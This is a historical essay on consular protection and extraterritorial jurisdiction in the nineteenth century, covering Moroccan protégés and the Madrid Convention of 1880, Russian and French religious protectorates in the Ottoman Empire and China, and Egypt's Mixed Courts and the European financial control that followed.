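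The sultan also lost jurisdiction over lawsuits against protégés. Anyone who wanted to sue one had to complain to the consul, who was often a merchant himself and might be doing business with the defendant.

### Why Jewish merchants wanted protection

Many protégés in the ports were Jews, who had particular reasons to seek foreign protection. They paid a special tax, and Islamic courts would not accept their spoken testimony against Muslims. Governors could extort money from Jewish merchants with little fear of the consequences, and Jews who travelled inland to trade risked robbery. In 1864 Sir Moses Montefiore, a leader of British Jewry, persuaded the sultan to issue a decree promising Jews just treatment, but complaints continued, and a consul's certificate of protection was easier to enforce than the decree.

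Merchants also sought protection to help them collect debts. Jewish merchants lent money and sold goods on credit to Muslims in the countryside, and a consul could press the Moroccan government to collect what they were owed. This no doubt made their debtors resent protection more.

Foreign protection did not necessarily take Jews out of Moroccan courts. Jessica Marglin's *Across Legal Lines* (2016) follows the Assarrafs, a family of Jewish merchants in Fez. They had Muslim notaries draw up their contracts and regularly used Islamic courts, and treated a consul's help as a further option. Much like the Ottoman merchants with several berats, they wanted to be able to choose between legal authorities.

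When Morocco's sultan tried to restrict foreign protection, Jewish organisations in Europe lobbied to keep it. They could reasonably argue that he was asking Jews to give up effective protection before he had provided a replacement.

### The Madrid Convention

Sultan Hassan I, who came to the throne in 1873, wanted to recover the taxpayers he had lost to foreign protection. The British minister, John Drummond Hay, supported him because Britain preferred a Moroccan government strong enough to keep rival powers out. After talks at Tangier failed, the powers met at Madrid in 1880. In *Mr. Evarts to Mr. Fairchild*, the American secretary of state told his delegate to expect a "friendly conference" on the protection that diplomats and consuls gave to "native Moors".

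France, with German support, refused to give up the protection of its merchants' semsars. The delegates signed a convention of 18 articles on 3 July. These were the main rules:

| Subject | Article | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legation staff | 2 | The head of a legation chooses his own Moroccan interpreters and employees |
| Consular staff | 3 | Each consul may protect one interpreter, one guard and two servants, and a secretary if he needs one |
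| Families | 6 | Protection covers a man's wife, children and young relatives in the same house, and his heirs do not inherit it |
| Foreigners' workers | 9 | They have no protection, but officials must notify the consul before arresting them |
| Semsars | 10 | The existing rules remain, except on taxes |
| Land | 11 | Foreigners may own land if the Moroccan government consents to the purchase |
| Taxes | 12–13 | Foreigners, protégés and semsars pay the farm tax and a gate tax on pack animals |
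| Exceptions | 16 | Each power may protect up to 12 more people for special services or other exceptional reasons |
| Equal treatment | 17 | Every power at the conference has the rights of the most favoured nation |

The convention also required legations and consuls to hand over yearly lists of their protégés. A Moroccan who came home with a foreign nationality had to choose, after a certain time, between obeying Moroccan law and leaving.

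Hassan did gain something from the convention. Consuls now had a fixed quota of protégés, protégés could not pass their status to their children, and people with foreign papers were supposed to pay tax on their land. The convention made only one exception to the inheritance rule, naming the Benchimols, a Jewish family in Tangier that had long served the French.

The sultan had asked the powers to restrict protection, but on the largest questions they confirmed it. Semsars kept their status, and their number could grow with every new trading house. The sultan's foreign minister could comment on the exceptional cases, but the foreign government made the final decision. People who already had protection by custom kept it, however many there were, as they had under the Ottoman rules of 1863. France's terms came from an agreement with France alone, but the clause on equal treatment now made them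 available to all the powers represented.

The tax articles were weaker than they looked. A protégé declared his property to his consul and paid the consul, so the sultan's officials had to rely on foreigners to assess and collect a Moroccan tax. The powers also had to agree on the details. The National Archives' *Convention. Right of Protection in Morocco* lists regulations dated 30 March 1881 for the two taxes, but Morocco collected little under them.

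The convention also made later changes harder. Before 1880 the sultan could at least try to bargain with one government at a time. Afterwards any government could refuse to give up its protégés unless all the others did the same. When the powers discussed another conference in 1887–88, Fava, in *Baron de Fava to Mr. Bayard*, asked the American government on Italy's behalf about a rumour that the American delegates had instructions never to renounce the right of protection, even if every other power wanted to. The conference did not take place.

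### Did protection bring down the Moroccan state?

*The Proposed Madrid Conference on Morocco, 1887–88* (Parsons, 2010) describes the meeting of 1880 as a British attempt to regenerate Morocco that was "not a success". Mohammed Kenbib, a Moroccan historian who wrote a long study of the protégés, sees protection as one of the main ways Europeans wore down the sultan's authority before France took control in 1912.

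Some protégés were important enough to make this plausible. In 1884 France gave protection to the sharif of Wazzan, the head of a religious brotherhood with followers across northern Morocco and in Algeria. The sultan lost tax revenue when a merchant left his jurisdiction, but when the sharif left it, he could lose the loyalty of the sharif's followers.

But the state had other serious problems. The peace with Spain in 1860 had imposed an indemnity of 20 million *duros*, far more than the treasury held, and the treaty of 1856 prevented the sultan from raising customs duties to pay it. Foreign loans and a civil war followed in the 1900s. Even without protégés, Morocco would have struggled to pay for an army that could resist France.

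Protection probably did the most damage by obstructing tax reform. In 1901 Sultan Abd al-Aziz of Morocco announced a single tax on farming, the *tertib*, with no exemptions. Without the consent of a dozen foreign governments, he could not collect it from foreigners and protégés, and so could not tax the rich on equal terms. Not all of those governments had consented until 1903. By then he had stopped collecting the old taxes, and many people were paying neither. The reform had other opponents, including governors who would lose income, so the powers' delay was not the only reason it failed.

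The same shared rights may also have delayed annexation, since they gave every power a reason to object if one of them took over. In 1905, when France was pressing a programme of reforms on Morocco, the sultan asked for a new conference of the states that had signed at Madrid. *Europe and Africa* attributes the request to the German minister's influence and describes it as a direct challenge to the French plan. Germany was defending its own interests. The powers met at Algeciras in 1906, but Morocco kept its formal independence only until 1912.

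France then found the protégés as inconvenient as the sultans had. In the early 1950s, some 40 years into the French protectorate, the United States' *Counter-Memorial* to the International Court of Justice still claimed the right to protect "certain native Moroccans".

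## Religious protection as a ground for intervention in the Ottoman Empire and China

When a foreign state claimed to protect all the Catholics or all the Orthodox in the Ottoman Empire, no government could list the people covered. In Morocco, by contrast, the Madrid Convention limited each consul to a few protégés and required him to submit their names every year. A merchant who bought a berat had asked for protection and could give it up, but the French considered a Catholic peasant protected because of his baptism, even if he had never heard of the claim. The number of people covered rose with every birth and conversion, and the sultan's officials could not reduce it by checking papers.

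The claim also widened what a foreign state could complain about, because an ambassador who protected a church could take up any dispute involving the church or its members, not just the affairs of a single merchant. In 1839 William Young, the British consul in Palestine and Syria, reported that the "petty quarrels" between the Latin, Greek and Armenian convents had mattered little while one side could settle them by paying the Turkish authorities a larger bribe. *The Crimean War* quotes his report, which also lists Russia, France, Naples and Sardinia as donors of recent presents to the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. Bribes were less likely to end a quarrel once governments backed the monks.

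### What Russia obtained in 1774

France had the oldest claim to religious protection in the Ottoman Empire. Sonyel traces it to the capitulations of 1673 and 1740, and notes that Austria's treaties of 1699, 1718 and 1739 seemed to give Austria a similar position. The French capitulations dealt mainly with foreign clergy, pilgrims and the holy places, but French diplomats gradually stretched them to cover the sultan's own Catholic subjects, above all the Maronites of Mount Lebanon, an eastern church in communion with Rome. By the nineteenth century Russia was claiming to protect the Orthodox and then the Armenians, while Britain and Prussia did the same for the few Protestants. The Ottomans responded by claiming to protect Muslims under Russian, French and British rule, but could not enforce this claim.

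Russia relied on the treaty of Küçük Kaynarca, which ended a six-year war in 1774. In article 7 the Porte promised to protect the Christian religion and its churches. The Presidential Library's *Kuytchuk-Kainadzhirsky peace treaty between Russia and Turkey signed* translates the pledge as "a solid defense of the Christian churches". The same article let Russian ministers make representations about one new church in Constantinople and its clergy. Article 14 allowed Russia to build this church and keep it under its minister's protection. Later Russian governments combined the Porte's general promise with Russia's right to speak for this one church, and claimed a right to protect the Orthodox throughout the empire.

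The historian Roderic Davison argued that Russia had read far more into these articles than they contained. The commonly cited text describes the church as "of the Greek ritual", which made it easy to link the building to the church of the sultan's Greek Orthodox subjects. The Turkish text printed by the Ottoman historian Cevdet Pasha lacks this phrase and calls the building the "dosografa" church. Davison used archival records in *The Church of "Dosografa" in the Treaty of Küçük Kaynarca* to show that a single miswritten letter had worked against the Ottomans.

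Many historians have read the treaty as the Russians did, and Schrek (2023) still treats it as giving the tsar the right to protect Ottoman Christians. Davison's reading seems closer to the wording. If the negotiators had meant Russia to speak for every Christian in the empire, they would hardly have needed to give it permission to speak for one church.

Article 16 did give Russia a broader right, but it applied to provinces. Russia had to return Moldavia and Wallachia, two self-governing Christian principalities on the lower Danube that it had occupied, and in exchange its envoys could "speak in favor" of them at the Porte. Taki (2015), in *Limits of Protection*, finds that for some forty years afterwards Russia defended provinces that its armies had occupied and returned, and hardly tried to act for the Orthodox as a whole. Most of its complaints were about taxes, church lands and the conduct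 of governors, and had little to do with worship.

Taki also shows that the idea of Russian protection came from the principalities. Their rulers and nobles had been asking the tsars for it since 1656, and the tsars at first refused for fear of angering the sultan. During the war of 1768–74 the nobles wrote accounts of the privileges that early sultans had supposedly granted their countries, including one that Taki considers an invented legal tradition. Russian negotiators then borrowed from these accounts. A foreign power could claim to protect a whole community without asking its members, but the claim was much easier to make when local leaders wanted protection and could supply the arguments.

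### Menshikov's demand in 1853

The dispute that led to the Crimean War began over churches in Jerusalem and Bethlehem. In 1850 France demanded that the Porte return certain holy places to the Catholics, who made up less than 6 per cent of Jerusalem's population. Louis-Napoleon, soon to be Emperor Napoleon III, owed much to Catholic supporters at home. In February 1852 the sultan gave the Catholics the keys they wanted and assured the Orthodox that their rights had not changed, but Russia protested.

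A year later Tsar Nicholas I sent Prince Menshikov to Constantinople with a party that included the chief of staff of the Black Sea Fleet. *France and the Levant* says Russia had a reasonable case on the holy places, and it soon obtained a settlement on them. Menshikov also sought a treaty acknowledging Russia's protectorate over all the sultan's Orthodox subjects, who numbered 13.5 million by one estimate. Britain objected that this would give Russia a perpetual right to interfere.

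On 5 May Menshikov gave the Porte five days to answer. The foreign minister, Rifat Pasha, replied that the Porte would respect the Orthodox Church's privileges, but that it would lose its independence if it guaranteed them to another state. Menshikov reduced his demand from a treaty to a convention and then to a diplomatic note, but he still wanted the sultan to make the promise to Russia. An Ottoman assembly of 46 officials and religious scholars rejected the demand by 43 votes to 3, and Menshikov left on 21 May. In June the sultan issued a decree that confirmed the church's privileges but gave Russia no say in enforcing them.

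Lord Malmesbury, a former British foreign secretary, explained the objection to the House of Lords on 27 May by imagining a Catholic power demanding a treaty with the British sovereign to guarantee the rights that Parliament had granted to Irish Catholics. Hansard's *Russia and the Porte* records his warning that Russia would become "the arbiter between the Sultan and his subjects". When Britain went to war the next year, it also complained in its official statement, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, that Menshikov's demands affected "many millions of Turkish subjects".

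Lord Beaumont said in the same debate that the Orthodox patriarch and his synod had denied wanting Russian protection. They may have meant it, but the patriarch held office under the sultan and could hardly have said anything else. According to Taki, patriarchs had told the faithful to stay loyal to the sultan at the start of each war with Russia.

### Lebanon, 1860–61

The peace treaty of 1856 was meant to end such claims. The sultan had issued a decree promising his Christian subjects equality. The powers agreed that the decree gave them no right, together or separately, to interfere between him and his subjects, but French troops landed at Beirut in 1860.

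In the spring of 1860 fighting broke out on Mount Lebanon between Maronite Christians and the Druze, whose religion grew out of Shia Islam. France backed the Maronites, and Britain had backed the Druze since the 1840s. The Druze won and killed thousands of Christians, many of whom had already surrendered. In July a mob in Damascus killed thousands more. Abd al-Qadir, an exiled Algerian leader who had spent years fighting the French, sheltered many of the survivors.

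Foreign protection may have added to the hostility. That June the acting British consul at the Dardanelles, William Abbott, complained that his French and Russian colleagues supported Christians "indiscriminately", even when the Christians were clearly in the wrong. He thought protecting only Christians stirred up religious hatred between them and Muslims. Abbott was not a neutral judge of rival consuls, and he was writing far from Lebanon. Land, taxes and a peasant revolt against Maronite landlords had also divided people on Mount Lebanon.

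On 3 August the Porte and five European powers signed a protocol at Paris in which, as Sonyel reports, each power promised not to seek exclusive influence in Syria. France sent some 6,000 soldiers, at first for six months. When they arrived in mid-August, the Ottoman foreign minister, Fuad Pasha, was already there with troops. He had well over a hundred people executed in Damascus, including the governor, which left the French little reason to march on the city. The French troops left Syria in June 1861.

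The settlement that month made Mount Lebanon a self-governing district of the empire. The sultan appointed its governor with the powers' agreement, and the governor had to be a Christian from outside the mountain. A council of twelve represented the religious communities. France had wanted a Maronite governor, but the first was Davud Pasha, an Armenian Catholic from Constantinople. The Maronites gained a Christian governor, but France, their protector, had to share its influence with three other powers and Britain, the protector of the Druze.

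### Missions and land in China

France built up its claim in China by treaty. The treaty of Whampoa (1844) let the French build churches in the five open ports and required Chinese officials who caught a French missionary anywhere else to deliver him unharmed to a French consul. In 1846 the emperor promised by edict to return some old church buildings. After a magistrate in Guangxi had the missionary Auguste Chapdelaine put to death in 1856, France joined Britain in the second Opium War. The French treaty of 1858 allowed missionaries to travel inland with passports and Chinese people to practise Christianity without punishment.

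The Franco-Chinese convention of 1860 repeated the promise to return confiscated church property. Its Chinese text also said that French missionaries could rent and buy land in any province and build on it as they pleased. The French text, which the treaty of 1858 had made authoritative, did not contain this clause. The most likely author of the clause is Louis Delamarre, a missionary who was interpreting for the French. The Chinese government could have rejected it, but in 1865 it agreed with the French minister, Jules Berthemy, that missions could buy land inland if the deed named the local Catholic community as the owner.

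France issued passports to Catholic missionaries of any nationality, so Italian and Belgian priests also took their complaints to its legation in Peking. Chinese converts remained under Chinese courts, and their treaty right to worship did not entitle them to French help in disputes over debts or land boundaries. In practice, however, a missionary could present almost any convert's lawsuit as persecution.

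### A temple at Liyuantun

Joseph Esherick's *The Origins of the Boxer Uprising* (1987) describes a lawsuit of this kind that lasted for decades. In 1869 the people of Liyuantun, a north China village near the border between Shandong and Zhili, divided up the property of a run-down temple to the Jade Emperor. The Christian families took the temple site as their share and gave it to a missionary for a church. Other villagers said the temple belonged to everyone and went to court. The magistrate ruled for the Christians because there was an agreement dividing the land.

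In 1887 the Christians tried again to build, and their opponents pulled down the work and put up a temple. Local officials arranged a compromise that would leave the temple standing and give the Christians land elsewhere, but the French legation insisted on the original site. By then the complaint had passed from the converts to their missionary, then to the mission, the legation and the Zongli Yamen, the Chinese foreign office. The Yamen sent it back down through the provincial governor to the local magistrate, who now had orders to follow. In 1892 the officials handed the site to the Christians.

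People handling a case at higher levels knew less about the village where it began. The missionary heard mainly from his converts, and the French minister heard mainly from the mission. The magistrate could talk to both sides, but his superiors wanted the legation to stop complaining, and he could lose his post if the complaints continued. Joining the church therefore gave litigants an advantage, and some joined for that reason. Missionaries knew this and tried to turn such applicants away, with varying success.

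In 1871 the Zongli Yamen proposed that missionaries stay out of lawsuits and that converts be treated like any other subjects, but the powers would not agree. In 1899 it tried almost the opposite, giving Catholic bishops a rank equal to a provincial governor's so that they could settle cases locally with officials. This came too late for Liyuantun. The temple's defenders had called in Zhao Sanduo, a local boxing teacher, and in 1898 his followers rose under a slogan that called for supporting the Qing and destroying the foreigners.

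### Tianjin and Jiaozhou

In 1870, rumours spread in Tianjin that French nuns were kidnapping children for their orphanage and using the children's eyes and hearts for medicine. The nuns did pay people who brought them children, and many of the children arrived sick and died. On 21 June the French consul, Henri Fontanier, fired at the local magistrate in front of an angry crowd but hit the magistrate's servant. The crowd killed Fontanier and about twenty other foreigners, including ten nuns and three Russians whom it apparently took for French. It also killed several dozen Chinese Christians.

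French warships gathered off the coast, but France went to war with Prussia in July and could not fight China as well. The Chinese government executed 16 people, exiled two officials, paid an indemnity of more than 400,000 taels and sent a mission to France to apologise, but it ceded no territory to France.

Germany gained a port in 1897 after far fewer deaths. On 1 November a band of men killed two German missionaries, Richard Henle and Franz Nies, in a village in Juye county, Shandong. Their bishop had moved his mission from French to German protection some years earlier. Within a week, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered his East Asian squadron to Jiaozhou Bay, where it landed troops on 14 November. In March 1898 China leased the bay to Germany for 99 years and granted it railway and mining rights in Shandong. China also dismissed the province's governor and paid for three churches.

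### Cause or pretext

The murders at Juye drew a stronger foreign response than the worse violence at Tianjin, which suggests that protecting missionaries and Christians was not the main cause of intervention. The German navy had been looking for a Chinese base for years and had surveyed Jiaozhou before the Juye murders. The missionaries' deaths determined when the Kaiser acted and gave him a justification for taking a base he already wanted.

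The powers' response to the Armenian massacres of 1894–96 is even harder to explain by religious protection. Ottoman troops, irregulars and mobs killed tens of thousands of Armenians, and many estimates exceed 100,000. The powers had a better legal basis for acting than Russia had in 1853, because in the Treaty of Berlin (1878) the Porte had promised reforms in the Armenian provinces and the powers had undertaken to supervise them. Yet they sent only notes and a reform plan. Russia did not want an autonomous Armenia on its border, and none of the other powers would act alone.

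Nicholas I's motives are harder to judge. In January 1853 he discussed with the British ambassador what should happen to the Ottoman lands if the empire collapsed, and approved a plan to attack the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles. This makes the protectorate look like a cover for conquest. But he could have accepted the settlement of the holy places as a success and prepared for war later. Instead he risked facing a European coalition to obtain a guarantee for the Orthodox, and he may well have believed that he owed it to them.

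Lebanon is the best evidence that religious protection could cause an intervention. France had interests in Syria, including silk, but it would have had great difficulty landing troops there without the massacres, and it withdrew them within a year. France's rivals still had to consent to the landing, and no power obtained such consent to intervene for the Armenians. A claim to protect a community gave a foreign power a ground for intervention, but whether it intervened depended largely on the powers' interests and their fear of one another.

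### What protection cost the protected

A power that took up a community's cause could abandon it at a peace conference. In the war of 1768–74, the Wallachian nobles told the Russian commander that by answering Catherine II's call to rise they had "embittered the Turks against the country". They begged her not to return Wallachia to the sultan, but she did. Taki notes that nobles and clergy who helped the Russians in Russia's wars with the Ottomans faced severe punishment unless they emigrated, as many did. The treaty clauses on the principalities were partly meant to prevent reprisals against those who stayed.

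In China, the Vatican came to see French protection as a danger to Catholics. During the Sino-French War of 1883–85, mobs attacked converts as friends of the enemy. Pope Leo XIII told the emperor in a letter in 1885 that the missionaries came from many nations and had no political purpose. The Chinese government was keen to deal with the pope because he could not use force against China, and Li Hongzhang sent John George Dunn, an Englishman in the Chinese customs service, to Rome. In 1886 Leo chose Antonio Agliardi as his representative in Peking. The French government, although it was removing nuns from schools at home, threatened to break off relations with the Vatican and stop paying the clergy in France. Leo gave way and did not send Agliardi. No papal delegate took up residence in China until 1922.

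French protection was of little use to most converts in 1900. The Boxers, bands of young men who believed that rituals made them bulletproof, had begun attacking Christians in Shandong and spread across the north China plain. In June the court sided with them against the foreign powers. Common estimates put the dead at about 30,000 Chinese Catholics and 2,000 Chinese Protestants, compared with some 200 missionaries and their family members. Most of the victims lived in villages that foreign soldiers did not reach until the killing was over. In Peking, however, about 40 French and Italian sailors helped more than 3,000 people, nearly all of them Chinese Christians, to hold the North Cathedral for two months until an international army arrived.

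## Consular courts and the Mixed Courts in Egypt

In nineteenth-century Egypt, someone who wanted to sue a Frenchman usually had to bring the case before the French consul, whereas in China a convert's lawsuit stayed in a Chinese court even when the French minister interfered in it. From 1876 the Mixed Courts, which had both foreign and Egyptian judges, took over most civil suits between Egyptians and foreigners. The Egyptian government had proposed these courts to weaken the consuls, but foreign creditors soon used them to sue the government.

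### One debt and several consuls

Consuls in Egypt had more power than the capitulations had given them. Elsewhere in the Ottoman Empire, local courts could try a dispute between a foreigner and an Ottoman subject as long as the foreigner's consular dragoman was present. Scott (1908), in *The Law Affecting Foreigners in Egypt*, explains how this safeguard let consuls in Egypt take over these cases. An Egyptian had to ask the consul to send the dragoman, and the consul would first ask to see the evidence. If the Egyptian won, only the consul could enforce the judgment, and he might rehear the case before doing so. Egyptians found it simpler to go straight to the consul, and consuls came to treat hearing these cases as their right. More than 15 consuls held courts, and most had no legal training, although Britain, France and Italy employed some trained judges.

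Suppose an Egyptian merchant has sold cotton on credit to three partners, a Frenchman, an Italian and a Greek, who each owe him 10,000 piastres. A Merchant Court could in principle hear the case, but the partners refuse to appear there and their consuls support their refusal.

1. The merchant files a suit at each of the three consulates, and three judges apply three different laws to the same sale.
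2. The Greek claims compensation because the cotton was damp. His consul has no authority over an Egyptian, so the Greek has to bring this claim separately in an Egyptian court.
3. The merchant wins all three suits. The Frenchman can appeal to Aix, the Italian to Ancona and the Greek to Athens, and the merchant must pay a lawyer in each city or give up.
4. Meanwhile, one of the partners transfers his warehouse to a British friend. To get at the warehouse, the merchant has to start again at a fourth consulate.

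An example with invented figures shows how separate suits and appeals abroad could affect credit. Suppose a merchant is owed 30,000 piastres and must bring three suits to recover it. Each suit costs him 1,000 piastres and he has an 80 per cent chance of winning it, but half the time the loser appeals abroad and he gives up. He can expect to collect 12,000 piastres and keep 9,000 after costs. If he could recover the whole debt through one suit in a local court, with the same chance of winning and no appeal abroad, he could expect to keep 23,000.

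A sensible merchant would therefore demand cash or charge foreigners more for credit. Artunç and Saleh quote a remark that "no wise Egyptian" went into partnership with a foreigner or accepted his surety. They also found evidence that some non-Muslims became protégés to come under the same court as their European partners.

Foreigners could pursue claims against the Egyptian government more easily, because they could ask their consul to present the claim as a diplomatic matter. The American quarterly VQR retells an anecdote in which the khedive has a window closed during an audience because he fears he will owe his European visitor compensation if the visitor catches a cold.

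### What Nubar asked for and what he got

In 1867 Nubar Pasha, an Armenian minister of the khedive Ismail, wrote a report attacking this "Judicial Babel". He said that the capitulations survived only in name and that consuls had replaced their terms with arbitrary custom. He wanted one law for everyone in the country and courts independent of both the consuls and the Egyptian government. Under his plan, judges would decide what the government owed a foreigner, instead of consuls settling the matter with threats.

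Nubar was willing to appoint foreign judges to achieve this. Egypt had already hired foreigners for its army and railways, and he expected Egyptian judges to learn from foreign colleagues as Egyptian engineers had. GUST's *Belgian Diplomacy and the Creation of Mixed Courts in Egypt* quotes him as saying that "the cornerstone of the Reform is the European judge".

The news caused panic among Europeans in Egypt. A French government commission concluded that Nubar had exaggerated, but that the abuses were real. It also thought consuls had gained so much power largely because the Egyptian courts were incompetent. This criticism of the courts had some basis. According to Gatteschi, whom Scott cites, the presidents of the old mixed commercial court at Alexandria had included an arsenal guard, a railway inspector and an admiral.

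An international commission met in Cairo in 1869–70 to consider a revised plan. The Franco-Prussian War interrupted the talks, and Nubar had to go to Constantinople to reassure the Porte that the reform would not weaken its sovereignty over Egypt. The scheme changed considerably during the negotiations.

| | Nubar's report, 1867 | His draft of 1869 | The courts that opened in 1876 |
|---|---|---|---|
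| Judges | Half Egyptian in commercial courts, and an Egyptian majority on appeal | Foreign majority | Foreign majority |
| Crimes by foreigners | European judges with a mixed jury | The new courts, with a mixed jury | Consuls, except for petty offences and crimes involving the courts' own staff |
| Suits against the government and the ruling family's estates | Not a separate part of the plan | The new courts, even if the other party was Egyptian | The new courts, if the other party was foreign |

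France held out longest. It agreed in November 1874, subject to several conditions, including a special commission of appeal judges for claims already pending against the government. Other powers then obtained the same concessions. UK Parliament's *Agreement between Great Britain and Egypt, respecting Judicial Reforms in Egypt* records that Britain's agreement of 31 July 1875 also entitled it to any terms Egypt later granted another power. As in Morocco after 1880, a concession to one power could extend to all the others.

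The powers accepted the Mixed Courts for a five-year trial and kept the right to return to the old system. They renewed the courts repeatedly, sometimes for only a year at a time, so the Egyptian government always had to consider that the consuls might recover their former powers.

### How the Mixed Courts worked

Ismail inaugurated the Mixed Courts in June 1875, and they began hearing cases on 1 February 1876. By 1908 they included courts of first instance at Alexandria, Cairo and Mansourah, a town in the Nile Delta, and a court of appeal at Alexandria. A cotton merchant with three partners could now sue them all in one case, under one law, and answer their appeals without leaving Egypt.

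The Mixed Courts applied law that came mainly from French codes. Lawyers could use Arabic, French or Italian, and later English, but the judges worked in French. In 1908, 41 of the 61 judges were foreigners. Three foreign judges and two Egyptians heard ordinary civil cases, with a foreigner presiding, and two merchants joined them in commercial cases. The Cairo court and the court of appeal had Egyptian presidents, but their role was only honorary.

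The Egyptian government appointed the foreign judges but needed their home governments' approval. It could not remove them or give them decorations, and all judges of the same rank received the same salary. These rules made it hard for the khedive to influence the judges, but no similar rule kept a judge from sharing the outlook of the foreign community he lived in.

Consuls still tried most crimes by their nationals, civil suits between two people of the same foreign nationality, and marriage and inheritance cases. Disputes between Egyptians were supposed to stay in Egyptian courts.

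The "mixed interest" doctrine brought many of those disputes into the Mixed Courts as well. Brown (1995), in *Law and Imperialism*, says the judges could hear any civil case that involved a foreign interest, "however remotely". For example, if two Egyptians disputed a farm on which a Greek held a mortgage, the Mixed Courts could take the case because the outcome could affect the Greek's security. They could also hear cases involving an Egyptian company if some of its shareholders were foreign. Hoyle (1983), in *The Mixed Courts of Egypt, 1875-1949*, finds that the courts assumed jurisdiction over large companies and institutions between 1886 and 1895. According to Artunç and Saleh, they eventually covered nearly all commercial life.

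The doctrine also gave Egyptians a new way to choose a court. A merchant who preferred the Mixed Courts could try to transfer part of his claim to a foreigner instead of becoming a protégé. His Egyptian opponent might then have to defend himself in French, before a mostly foreign bench, over a contract between two Egyptians.

### Creditors against the khedive

Ismail stopped paying his short-term debts in April 1876, two months after the courts began work, and in May he issued a decree combining his debts on new terms. Foreign creditors could now sue. Under the old system, they would have asked their consuls to complain, and Ismail might have put the consuls off with promises or a new loan. The courts could not cancel an administrative measure, but they could decide whether it infringed a foreigner's existing rights. The judges held that Ismail could not alter foreigners' contracts by decree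 unless the powers agreed, and they ruled against both his treasury and the *daira*, the administration of his estates.

The courts had not yet heard a case when Ismail sold his Suez Canal shares to Britain in 1875, so the encyclopedia entry *Mixed Courts* cannot be right that decisions like these forced the sale. The judgments of 1876–78 did put him under pressure. He left many unpaid, and the judges depended on his own officials to enforce them, but creditors could register an unpaid judgment as a charge on land. In 1878 the Rothschilds agreed to lend Egypt £8.5 million, secured on estates that Ismail's family had given up. Creditors with judgments claimed the same land, and the bank held back part of the loan.

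The judgments also gave governments with much less money at stake than Britain or France a legal ground for complaint. In April 1879 Ismail decreed his own settlement of the debt. Germany protested the next month that he had violated the international agreement that created the courts, and other powers supported the protest. The sultan deposed Ismail in June. Britain and France had also quarreled with him over control of his ministries, so the judgments were only part of the case against him. But by turning a default on bankers' loans into a breach of an agreement with more than a dozen governments, the judgments made it easier for the powers to act together.

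Nubar had wanted judges to decide claims against the government because consuls could inflate them. The judges may well have rejected some unfounded claims, but they also made valid ones harder to evade, and Ismail faced a great many valid claims.

In 1880, after the khedive's fall, a Law of Liquidation fixed what each class of creditor would receive and stopped them from suing for more. The Mixed Courts accepted this reduction because the powers had consented to it. The creditors' new right to sue had been effective against the khedive, but the powers could still take it away.

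### Whom the courts served

The debt cases are the best evidence that the courts were an instrument of foreign capital, and mortgages provide further evidence. Foreign lenders could have the courts sell a defaulting farmer's land, and by 1913 the government was worried enough to forbid creditors from seizing farms of up to five feddans (about two hectares). Egypt also needed the powers' consent to apply many new laws to foreigners. Scott, who taught law in Cairo, complained that the system threatened to prevent useful legislation, but he thought it would be madness for foreigners to give up their privileges without new safeguards.

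Hoyle describes the judgments against Ismail as showing that even Egypt's ruler was subject to the law. They did show this, but Ismail's subjects benefited less than foreigners did. Foreigners could sue the government in the Mixed Courts, but the powers had dropped Nubar's proposal to let Egyptians do the same.

Brown argues that Europe did not impose the Mixed Courts, because the Egyptian government had worked for years to create them as a limit on the capitulations. His strongest evidence of British frustration and of nationalist lawyers and judges comes from the separate National Courts, which opened in 1883 for disputes between Egyptians and also used codes based on French law. That evidence shows that Egyptians could take over a French-style legal system and use it against the British, but it is weaker as evidence about the Mixed Courts, where most of the judges were foreign.

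British officials often found the Mixed Courts an obstacle. In 1896 Britain had Egypt's debt commissioners release £500,000 for a military expedition to Dongola, in the Sudan. Creditors' representatives sued, and the Mixed Courts ordered the Egyptian government to return the money, so Britain had to find the funds elsewhere. The judges were defending bondholders rather than Egyptian independence, but in this case that meant ruling against the occupying power's wishes.

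During the First World War, William Brunyate, a British legal official, proposed merging the Mixed and National Courts, appointing many more British judges and making English the main language. Egyptian nationalists opposed the plan, which they saw as little short of annexation, and for a time preferred to keep the courts separate. Britain dropped the plan after the uprising of 1919.

Businesspeople valued the courts mainly because they could usually know in advance which law would apply to their contracts. This certainty had limits because, as Scott points out, the two chambers of the court of appeal could decide the same legal question differently, as could the lower courts when hearing appeals from minor cases. Hoyle reports that a full session of the appeal court later gained the power to settle such conflicts.

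Much of the praise for the Mixed Courts came from people who had worked in or with them. Brinton (1926), in *The Mixed Courts of Egypt*, quotes Sir Maurice Amos, a British adviser to the Egyptian government, who called them the most successful international institution in history "next to the Church". But they had a good reputation abroad too. Erpelding (2024) notes that legal writers between the world wars cited their decisions alongside those of major Western courts.

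### Montreux and the end of the courts

The consuls' criminal courts were much harder to defend. VQR describes a murder case with four defendants. Italy tried two of them at Ancona, where one received solitary confinement for life and the other a lighter sentence. A Greek court gave the third a very light punishment. The fourth, a local Jew, tried to prove that he was Greek, but an Egyptian court condemned him to death.

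From the 1920s, nationalists campaigned to abolish the Mixed Courts along with other institutions that limited Egypt's sovereignty. In May 1937, at Montreux, the powers agreed to end the capitulations in Egypt. The Mixed Courts took over foreigners' criminal trials from the consuls but had to close after 12 years. The agreement also ended the mixed interest doctrine, so the nationality of the parties decided which court heard a case, even if a foreigner had an indirect stake in the result. The Mixed Courts closed in October 1949, and the National Courts took over their work.

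## Egyptian ministers under foreign financial control and British occupation

Judges in the Mixed Courts could order the khedive Ismail to pay his creditors, but Egyptian ministers, provincial governors and village headmen had to collect the money from Egyptian villages. From 1876 Europeans supervised the ministers more and more closely, and after 1882 Britain also decided which of them could stay in office.

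### Who controlled what

In May 1876 Ismail consolidated debts of £91 million, about ten times the state's annual revenue, and set up the Caisse de la Dette, a commission that received the taxes he had pledged to his creditors and paid the bondholders. France, Austria and Italy each chose a commissioner. The British government declined to, so George Goschen, a politician who negotiated for the bondholders, picked Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer. Baring returned as Britain's consul-general in 1883 and dominated Egypt until 1907. His *Modern Egypt* (Cromer, 1908) is one of the fullest accounts of these years and also a defence of his own part in them.

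Goschen's settlement of November 1876 added two controllers, a British one for revenue and a French one for expenditure. The powers changed the arrangement twice in the next three years.

| Body or office | From | What the Europeans did | What Egyptians still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caisse de la Dette | May 1876 | Received the pledged taxes and paid bondholders | Collected the taxes |
| First controllers | November 1876 | Supervised income and spending | Gave the orders and ran the ministries |
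| Railway board | November 1876 | Held three of the five seats | Held the other two |
| European ministers | Late 1878 | Ran finance and public works | Ran the other ministries |
| Second controllers | November 1879 | Could investigate anything, and sat in the cabinet without a vote | Voted, signed and enforced |

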